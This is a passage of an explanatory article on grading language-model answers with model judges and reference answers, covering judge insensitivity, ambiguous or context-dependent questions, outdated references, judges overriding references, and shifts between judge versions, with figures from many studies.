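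The judges scored each claim on a scale, and Chen, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge gave the same verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56.1% of the meaningful edits, the highest rate, and Llama 4 Scout after 9.3%, the lowest. Verdicts changed in 44.5% of cases when the edit widened a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", and in 21.0% when it deleted a hedge.

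Judges miss a lot but still agree well with human labels, possibly because superficial features also predict those labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to pick the preferred response in each pair using features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Random guessing would be right half the time. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench and 54.7% of those in RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of its responses. RewardBench's designers had tried to prevent a bias toward long answers by making sure that preferred responses weren't longer overall than rejected ones, but this created the opposite bias, so choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

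A judge could thus agree with two thirds of MT-Bench's human votes without checking whether the answers are correct. This doesn't prove that any real judge does this. People may prefer longer answers for their length, or longer answers may be better, and the study can't separate these explanations. It also didn't measure how much such labels inflate a judge's apparent accuracy, which would have required another round of human annotation.

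The sensitivity results also cover only one subtle quality, and the seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models. Comparing an answer with a correct reference is an easier task. In the solar-cell study, Opus 5.5 accepted almost no wrong answers when it had the computed answer, so low sensitivity isn't inevitable.

An evaluator can test both properties on the actual task with a few dozen verified answers. For the bookstore problem, the judge should accept "the books cost 280 dollars in total" and reject the same sentence with 295 in place of 280. If the judge is supposed to follow the reference, changing the reference from 280 to 295 should reverse both verdicts. A judge can pass all these tests and still produce wrong scores if the stored references are wrong, so a person has to check a sample of the references separately.

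## Questions with missing context or more than one right answer

A reference answer is a fair standard only if the question determines the answer and the reference model had the information needed to find it. Often one of these conditions fails:

- The question leaves out a fact that decides the answer, such as the country, the date or the patient's age.
- The candidate had a document, a conversation or a tool result that the reference model never saw.
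- The question has several correct answers, or competent people disagree about the answer.

A stronger reference model doesn't solve any of these problems. Its answer may be a good reply to the question it received and still be the wrong standard for judging the candidate.

### A legal limit with no country

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "What is the blood alcohol limit for drivers?" The usual limit is 0.08% in most of the United States and 0.05% in Germany. The reference model answers five times and gives the US limit each time, so the majority label is 0.08% with an agreement share of 100%. One candidate model asks which country the user means. Another answers 0.05% and explains that this is the German limit. A judge that follows the reference marks both responses wrong, although neither contains a mistake.

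More votes can't fix this label, because there is no error to outvote. They only make the majority answer more likely to reflect the model's usual assumption. If only 60% of the people who ask this question are American, the label 0.08% is right for 60% of them, regardless of how many samples are taken.

Adding other models to the vote helps only if they make different assumptions or point out that the country is missing. They seldom point it out. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries annotated with their possible readings and answers. The models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of responses. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions. Clarifying questions were even less common when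 the models were given relevant passages. These are all older models, and newer ones may ask more.

The same models did much better when Su and Cardie asked them directly whether a question was ambiguous. Most of them recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions. An evaluator can run this check before collecting votes, but a person has to review the results, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous.

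Split votes are hard to interpret too. If three samples give 0.08% and two give 0.05%, the model may be switching between countries or may not have learned the limit. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave models ten of their own earlier answers to a question and had them choose whether to ask for clarification, decline to answer, or answer. This made the models more accurate, but they still had trouble distinguishing unclear questions from ones they couldn't answer.

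The simplest remedy is to write the assumed country into the question and give the new wording to the reference model and every candidate. Someone has to choose the country, and covering five countries takes five questions and five labels. The new question also no longer tests whether a candidate detects missing context. An evaluator who wants to test that can keep the original wording and let the conversation continue. Baan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate a user who intended one particular reading of the question. The simulated user answered the candidate's clarifying question, and the candidate then gave a final answer. This requires at least two more model responses whenever a candidate responds with a clarifying question, and the simulated user can also make mistakes.

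### Supplying the context before grading

Many questions in common benchmarks lack context, and adding it can change which model wins. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five datasets, mostly from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o classified 18% of the queries as missing essential information, 19% as subjective and 76% as open-ended, with some overlap. Three models unanimously labeled 1,881 of the queries as needing more context.

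For each of these queries, the models wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each paired with a possible answer. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" might get the follow-up "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes." Together, the pairs described one imaginary user. People who reviewed a sample considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important, so roughly a quarter of the added context was probably unnecessary.

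Malaviya and colleagues then compared pairs of candidates with and without this context. The table shows how often each candidate in one of the pairs won. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2% | 48.8% | 39.1% | 53.0% |
| Evaluators only | 40.9% | 50.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
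| Evaluators and candidates | 52.8% | 33.0% | 68.1% | 31.8% |

The candidates answered without context in both of the first two rows, so comparing those rows isolates the effect of context on grading. Showing the context to model judges was enough to put GPT-4o ahead. Human judges still preferred Gemini, and switched to GPT-4o only when the candidates had also seen the context and written new responses. The human judges' switch may therefore show that GPT-4o was better at adapting to a described user, which is a different skill from answering well without a description. The human results are also less certain, because they come from at most 100 queries per row.

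Adding context raised agreement among the model judges by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the pair and the condition. It raised agreement among people by 3 to 9 points, but that increase was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts were better, since a list of explicit requirements gives every judge the same criteria to check.

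The study also suggests that, without context, GPT-4o tends to assume a user who is from a Western culture, has a middle or high income, and is young or middle-aged. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default responses as better suited to people in these groups than to others. Human ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with Gemini's (0.28 to 0.65), so this finding is tentative. If it's right, using such a model's answers as references would penalise candidates for answers that suit other users.

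### When the candidate has seen more than the judge or the reference model

A system that retrieves documents may answer from a page that neither the reference model nor the judge has read. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to determine the cost, although one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three attempts, but it identified the mistake after seeing the passages.

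*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026, tested this on seven public datasets. The same judge graded the same outputs with and without their *source*, meaning the article, passages or instructions that each output was supposed to be faithful to. The correct verdicts came from existing human labels or automatic checks.

On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving the cheapest judge the document raised accuracy far more than switching to the most expensive one.

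Giving the judge a source helped only when it was the correct one. The judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the correct source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source belonging to a different question. Gemini's results on 632 sentences from news summaries show that a reference could also hurt the evaluation when it was only one of many acceptable answers, even if the source was provided alongside it.

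| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| A reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article and a reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. The judge probably treated a true sentence as unsupported when the reference summary didn't mention it, even though the judge could have confirmed it in the article. Evaluators should therefore give the judge the source without the reference, unless the question has only one correct answer.

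A judge can find almost as many errors with a short excerpt as with the whole source. For answers to questions about retrieved passages, it found 92.7% of the marked errors with the whole source and 90.8% with only the three sentences most relevant to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Using the excerpts raised false complaints from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, but numbering the sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint reduced them to 2.88. The excerpt still has to contain the answer, and the passages retrieved for the solar-cell questions often didn't.

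Acting on verdicts from a judge that lacks the source can also make responses worse. In one experiment, models revised their responses after reading a judge's complaints, and a program checked what share of the original instructions the revisions followed. That share fell from 84% to 70% when the judge hadn't seen the instructions, and rose to 87% when the models were simply told to revise.

These results have several weaknesses. The researchers recorded 83 predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Some findings depend on how a program matches a judge's complaints to marked errors, and no person checked the matches. Under one matching method, showing the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%, but under a stricter one the share went from 95% to 92%. The LLM-AggreFact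 comparison avoids this problem because the judge only had to say whether each claim was supported. Many of the other experiments were run once, with a single judge. Showing the source also made almost no difference on long-document summaries, and it led the judge to find fewer errors in two of three translation pairs.

The study's tests of answering models show how unequal access to supporting material would affect grading against a reference label. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% of a set of factual questions correctly with no supporting material and 94.8% with all of it. If an evaluator used the answers written without the material to grade those written with it, the two could match only where the reference was right (44.6% of the questions) or the candidate was wrong (5.2%). A candidate with a true score of 94.8% would therefore get a proxy score of at most 49.8%.

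Giving the reference model the same material prevents this. When the material is a fixed document, this only requires a longer prompt. When each candidate runs its own searches, matching the material exactly would require a separate set of references for every candidate. It would also hide bad searches, because a candidate that retrieved the wrong page would get a reference based on the same page. If the benchmark is meant to measure searching as well as answering, the evaluator should write one reference from the best available source and use it for every candidate.

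### What keeping one answer does to scores

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" A revolution that year replaced King Charles X with King Louis-Philippe. If the stored reference is "Louis-Philippe", a candidate that answers "Charles X" is marked wrong, and the verdict on a candidate that names both depends on how strictly the judge reads the reference. ASQA contains 6,316 questions like this one, and by its standard a good answer should cover every listed reading and explain how they are related.

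The experiment by Baan and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on this choice. They used 1,832 AmbigQA questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous, with three readings each on average. They scored each model's answers once against a single randomly chosen reading and once against all the listed readings, accepting a match with any of them.

| Candidate | One reading accepted | Any listed reading accepted |
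|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 52.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 43.2% |

Accepting only one reading instead of all of them didn't change the order of these four models, but it lowered the score of the strongest, Gemini, the most. Gemini's lead over Qwen3-14B fell from 23.2 percentage points to 19.0. Gemini lost 16.5 points overall, which amounts to about 28 points on the ambiguous questions, since the choice makes no difference on the unambiguous ones. The score with all readings accepted is somewhat generous, because a user may have meant one particular reading, and Baan and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

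A reference model would usually answer the reading it defaults to, which favours candidates with the same default. That default can be strong, since Gemini gave an answer that fitted only some other reading about 5% of the time even when the question spelled out the intended one.

Storing every accepted answer avoids this penalty, but complete lists take a lot of work to make. Stelmakh and colleagues trained 27 annotators through self-study, a video session and an exam. They left out 417 questions with more than six readings, then dropped another 474 because annotators doubted the answers that AmbigQA listed. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports further faults in AmbigQA's lists, including missing readings, readings that the question doesn't support, and wrong answers. For its 100-question dataset, the researchers corrected the lists by hand and checked the answers against authoritative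 sources. A language model can suggest additional answers with little effort, but a person still has to confirm them.

The judge also needs to be told whether one answer from the list is enough. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* tested judges on answers that contained only half of an ASQA reference. The correct label for these answers was "partially supported", and the table shows how often the judges chose it under three different instructions.

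| Judge | Check each claim in the candidate answer | Apply a general rubric | Check each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

Checking only the claims in a candidate answer misses omissions, because an incomplete answer can contain no errors. Checking the candidate against each point in the reference instead used 28 to 29% more tokens than the general rubric. This method is right only if the answer has to be complete. If any single reading of the question is acceptable, it would penalise good answers for leaving out the others.

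### When competent people choose different ratings

Evaluators can't list accepted answers in the same way for ratings such as "toxic" or "helpful", because the instructions often leave room for interpretation. Human raters normally have to pick one rating per item, even if they consider two reasonable, and evaluators take the majority's choice as correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that, for such ratings, testing LLM judges against the majority's choice selects the wrong judges.

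Suppose people rate 100 comments. Sixty are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic, and 20 are toxic on one reasonable reading of the instructions but not on another. Forced to choose, the raters call those last 20 "not toxic". Judge A interprets every comment as the raters do but calls the 20 unclear ones "toxic", so it agrees with the raters 80% of the time. Judge B calls them "not toxic" and gets ten of the clear comments wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. B scores higher on the usual test, but a moderator who wants to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic would get the right decision on all 100 comments from A and on only 70 from B.

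Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose that raters and judges mark every rating they consider reasonable. The full distribution of forced choices isn't an adequate substitute, because very different opinions can produce the same distribution. For example, 30% of raters could choose "toxic" because 30% consider only that rating reasonable and 70% consider only "not toxic" reasonable, or because 60% consider both reasonable and pick one at random, while 40% accept only "not toxic".

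The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine judge models. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse in use than judges selected by the proposed one. In the toxicity task in an earlier version, which had eight judges, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last, but Mistral Small was the best at matching human decisions about which comments to remove. In a task on the fluency of summaries, one common measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than that of the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

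These comparisons are partly simulated. Raters in the human datasets had to pick one option, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second rating. They tried a range of values based on how the judge models behaved. The size of the improvement with real raters is therefore uncertain. The method also works only for ratings with a fixed set of options.

The cheapest remedy is to define a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Having raters mark every reasonable option takes more thought per item and so costs more. An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings can still use them, since in the simulations about 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct most of the problem. When only forced choices were available, comparing the distribution of human ratings with the distribution of the judge's ratings generally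 worked better than comparing majority labels. That comparison requires several human ratings per item, and the researchers also sampled each judge ten times.

### Leaving questions out

Some questions have no defensible answer, even after an evaluator adds context or accepts several answers. Excluding them takes little effort and keeps arbitrary labels out of the score, but it changes what the score measures. Removing every ambiguous question from Su and Cardie's sample would discard 575 of the 1,000. Without retrieved passages, the ten models averaged about 54% on the clear questions and 46% on the ambiguous ones, so the average score would rise from about 49% to 54% without any model improving. An evaluator who excludes questions should report how many and exclude the same ones for every candidate model.

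A person should decide which questions to exclude, because the agreement share is a poor guide. The blood alcohol question would stay in the benchmark because it got five votes out of five. A hard calculation with one certain answer might be excluded because the models got it wrong in different ways.

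## When the reference or the judge is out of date

Suppose a benchmark from early 2023 asks which country has the most people. The reference answer is China, but the correct answer is now India. A candidate that answers "India" could lose the point for any of these reasons:

- The reference is still "China", which was right when it was written and is now wrong.
- The evaluator has updated the reference to "India", but the judge learned from older text and rejects the answer as false.
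- The reference is "India" and the judge used to accept such answers, but its provider has replaced it with a stricter version.

A stale reference, a judge that overrides references, and a judge that has changed all lower the score by the same amount, so the score doesn't show the evaluator which problem occurred. The evaluator can check for a stale reference by comparing it with a recent source. They can test whether the judge overrides references by giving it a candidate answer that restates the reference, and whether the judge has changed by having it re-grade old answers whose correct verdicts are known.

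### References that used to be right

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, estimated how many references in five popular factual benchmarks were out of date by July 2025. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, looked up the current answers with an automated web search, and collected answers from eight models. They define three measures, all calculated on the time-sensitive questions only:

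- The *dataset drift score* is the share of references that differ from the current answer.
- The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share of questions on which a candidate gives the current answer and the reference marks it wrong.
- The *temporal alignment gap* is the share of a candidate's answers that match current facts, minus the share that match the references. If it is positive, the benchmark understates what the candidate knows.

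| Benchmark | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

Outdated references penalise only candidates that give the new answer. GPT-4o mini had the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks. The alignment gap was positive in 70% of the model-benchmark pairs.

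These drift scores are probably too high. Annotators reviewed 105 of the looked-up answers and found that 89.5% reflected the search results, so some apparent drift is lookup error. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful because its questions have yes-or-no answers, and even random answers would contradict only about half of the references. The eight models were also small or inexpensive, and dated from 2023 and 2024.

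BoolQ provides a passage with each question, which can make the problem worse. Qwen2.5-7B's alignment gap was 2.7 percentage points without the passages and −12.2 with them, apparently because the passages contained old facts and the model followed them. Giving a candidate the same material as the reference model makes grading fairer, but if the material is old, both will give the same outdated answer.

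A modest number of stale references can reverse a ranking. If a fifth of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are time-sensitive and the answers to 40% of those have changed, 80 references are stale. Suppose a newer model has current knowledge and answers 90% of the questions correctly, whether or not the answer has changed. It gets credit for 90% of the 920 questions with sound references, or 828, and for none of the others, so it scores 82.8%. An older model gives the answer that was correct when the benchmark was made on 88% of the questions, so it scores 88%. Its answers are still correct on only 88% of the 920, or about 81% of the benchmark. The older model therefore scores about 5 points higher, even though the newer one is about 9 points more accurate.

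Some references go out of date within a day. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, stores each reference as a program that recomputes the answer for a given date. When the researchers kept the answers from 14 September 2026 fixed, four of them were wrong on 15 September and right again on 16 September. An evaluator who checked only on the 14th and the 16th would have missed those errors.

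A change in score between two dates also doesn't show how much the references have changed. A DeepSeek model's total on 85 *LiveSearch* questions was the same on 14 and 16 September, because it gained six correct answers on questions whose reference had changed and lost six on questions whose reference hadn't.

### References that were out of date from the start

A model-written reference can be out of date on the day it's written, because the reference model's training data end at a cutoff date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) shows how often this could happen in law, using 115 questions whose answers depend on amendments to German statutes after 1 November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law has accepted emails since 1 January 2025, but the earlier version required a handwritten signature.

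| What the model could use | GPT-5.1: right outcome | GPT-5.1: right version of the law | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Statutes filtered by date (embedding search) | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

The table counts only answers that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave a perfect score. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no outcome, so a model can get the outcome right while applying the wrong law. Without help, GPT-5.1 never declined to answer, but its reasoning was never fully correct. If its answers had been used as references, they would have looked complete but mostly applied rules that were no longer in force.

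Taking the date from the question and retrieving only the statutory provisions in force on that date helped models more than web search did. On a separate set of questions about past events, web search favoured recent law. Models using it scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones.

Sampling the reference model repeatedly won't reveal an outdated answer, because the model may give it every time. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods on 3,511 questions about who held a position or owned a company. They measured how often each method ranked a fact that had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026 above one that hadn't, where chance is 50%. A method that measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning scored 54%, and other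 methods based on confidence scored 49 to 56%. The agreement share is therefore unlikely to flag stale references.

The models did carry some information about which facts had changed. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, and it ranked the pair correctly 80 to 93% of the time. It also worked on facts it had not been trained on. In a simulation where an evaluator could check only 20% of the answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% when the evaluator used the model's uncertainty about its first word.

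The classifier doesn't supply the new answer, and it needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't offer. The six models tested had at most 9 billion parameters. Evaluators can more easily use the study's baseline, which uses only how often a fact changed in the past. The baseline found 49% of the outdated answers with the same number of checks.

### Judges that override the reference

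Updating the references doesn't help if the judge doesn't grade by them. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones and instructing the judges to grade by the reference. The test used about 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change.

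For each question, the researchers wrote one candidate answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. Each judge graded both answers against both references. A judge that follows its instructions should reverse both grades when the reference is replaced. In a *random swap*, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the dataset. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, and the researchers kept it only if none of the 13 judges rated it correct.

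| Judge | SciQ accuracy, original reference | SciQ accuracy, random swap | FreshQA, points lost in random swap | FreshQA, points lost in plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 24.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 23.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 28.4 | 1.7 |
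| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.8 | none |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.4 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o's 49.8% is near chance because it rejected nearly every answer. In the random swaps on SciQ, it accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the replacement reference and correctly rejected 86% of those that didn't. The small Qwen3 reasoning model accepted 93% of the matching answers, but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. Rejecting matching answers lowers a candidate's score, while accepting contradicting ones raises it, so an evaluator can't correct for an overriding judge without knowing which error it makes.

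To test whether the judges' own knowledge caused the drop in accuracy, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly. They kept the questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the new reference. If judges were bad at following any unusual reference, accuracy should have dropped again. On Natural Questions it hardly changed, so the judges could compare answers with a reference when it matched their own answers.

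On these questions, it was the original reference that contradicted the judge, yet judges graded about as well with it as with their own answer. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the failure. Judges may override a reference mainly when they have strong evidence against it. Consistent with this, they lost more accuracy when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

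Most judges lost less than 5 points in the plausible swaps on FreshQA, which is fairly good news for evaluators who update their references. A real update usually concerns a fact that changes and resembles a plausible swap, such as a new office-holder in place of the old one. Many of the random swaps were absurd. One gave the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and a judge that rejects this wouldn't necessarily reject an updated reference that names a new prime minister.

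Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in larger models and is a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their figures support this only for models that answer without long internal reasoning, where size made no consistent difference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points across the eight combinations of dataset and swap. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ without reasoning and 13.8 with it. The 4-billion-parameter version still lost 40 points with reasoning, so both size and training probably matter.

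Asking GPT-4o, an older model, to reason step by step increased its loss in the random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. In 50 cases where this instruction turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the model always favored its own knowledge over the reference in its written reasoning. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference worked better but still left a loss of 34.1 points.

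A judge can also override an ordinary reference. Baan and colleagues checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference named an actress from the 2003 film. The candidate replied that the two children have no names, and the judge accepted this despite the reference. The verdict was arguably reasonable, since the candidate had answered the more obvious reading of the question.

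Overriding the reference is useful when it is wrong, which is a real possibility if a model wrote it. A judge like GPT-5, which follows the reference almost every time, will also follow an outdated one. The accuracy of the references therefore matters more as judges follow them more closely.

### Whether judges check that a document is still in force

Instead of a reference answer, some evaluators give the judge a register showing which documents are current. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when that register has gaps, using 48 cases in which one internet standard had replaced another. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer being judged cited the replaced one. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no statement that one had replaced the other.

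When the register entry was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the register would have caught all of them. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements, so the register listed 24 of the outdated documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No register | Register says "in force" | Same entry, labelled as an unverified note | Same entry, with a warning that the register is incomplete |
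|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete register than with none, and usually passed the outdated citation without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped the judges catch only a few of the citations they had missed because of the register. The warning restored most of those catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the incomplete register, GPT-5.5 never objected to an older standard that a newer one had only updated. With the warning, it did so in 8 of 48 cases, the same number as with no register. The judges seem to have responded to the warning by relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the register.

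A high catch rate alone can also mislead. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 citations of the same documents on dates when those documents were still in force. It was flagging old documents without comparing dates. Evaluators can detect this by including questions where the older document is the right answer.

The study covers one collection, in which a new document often repeats the title and abstract of the one it replaces. Contracts and regulations can change in less obvious ways, so judges may miss more of those changes.

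### Judges that change between two evaluations

A provider's new version of a judge can grade the same answers very differently from the old one. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had language models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using identical prompts. On 183 papers, the share that the judge would accept fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Repeating the reviews with the same version changed the verdict on at most 5 of about 24 papers.

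The fall was so large partly because the models used almost only the middle of the scale. Reviewers could give a rating from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as acceptance, but the twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. A drop of one point, from 3 to 2, turned an acceptance into a rejection. The order of the papers changed less. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73 even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Telling both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted didn't bring their acceptance rates closer. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

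New versions aren't always stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found a clear shift in severity in all five version changes it tested, but in no consistent direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three open models on research proposals and found that Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

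- If all scores move up or down and the order stays the same, the evaluator can convert old scores to the new scale.
- If items change places, no conversion can work, and the evaluator has to re-grade the old answers with the new judge.
- If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it for that task.

The last of these happened with Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each, so reading its explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of test items are enough to tell which kind of change has occurred.

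All these judges rated quality without a reference answer, which leaves much to their discretion. A judge that compares a short answer with a reference has less room to become stricter, so version changes probably matter less for that task, but none of these studies measured that.

When a company monitors a product continuously, a falling score could mean that the product has got worse or that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with *anchors*, a set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth new answer. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human ones can only come from the judge.

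Li's method monitors this gap by placing a series of imaginary bets that the judge has changed, and raises an alarm if the stake reaches a set threshold. The stake starts at 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the gap has moved in the predicted direction, or below 1 if it hasn't. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. In one experiment the judge scored five qualities, each of which could drift up or down, so there were ten series of bets. With a threshold of 100 for each, the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasted.

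An ordinary significance test doesn't hold its false-alarm rate at the chosen level if someone repeats it after every new observation, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Repeated this way on the same anchors, a test at the usual 5% level raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

A second set of bets tracks the scores of the new answers and can trigger a product alarm. If only the product alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the product. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm, called the guard window. The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and may trigger the product alarm first.

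Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers from two public datasets, 60 times for each condition. On one dataset, switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by only 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every fifth answer, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs, after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twentieth answer, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs. On the other dataset, the method detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs with 200 anchors.

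A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product appear to get worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 answers, and in 91 of 120 with a window of 50. The larger window is more accurate, but the method has to wait longer before attributing a change to the product.

Anchors should be about things that don't change, so that their human scores stay valid. If an anchor asks who runs a company and the company appoints someone new, a well-informed judge will disagree with the old label and the method will report that the judge has drifted. An evaluator who runs a benchmark only a few times a year doesn't need the bets, and can grade all the anchors once with each version of the judge and compare the results.

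### Upkeep

Each reference should have a source and a date on which it was known to be right. If the question itself includes a date ("Who was the prime minister on 1 December 2026?"), the reference never goes out of date. But the candidate then has to recall the situation on that date, which may be harder than knowing the current one. On German law questions set in the past, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from its own knowledge and 81% when Prior and colleagues gave it statutes filtered by date.

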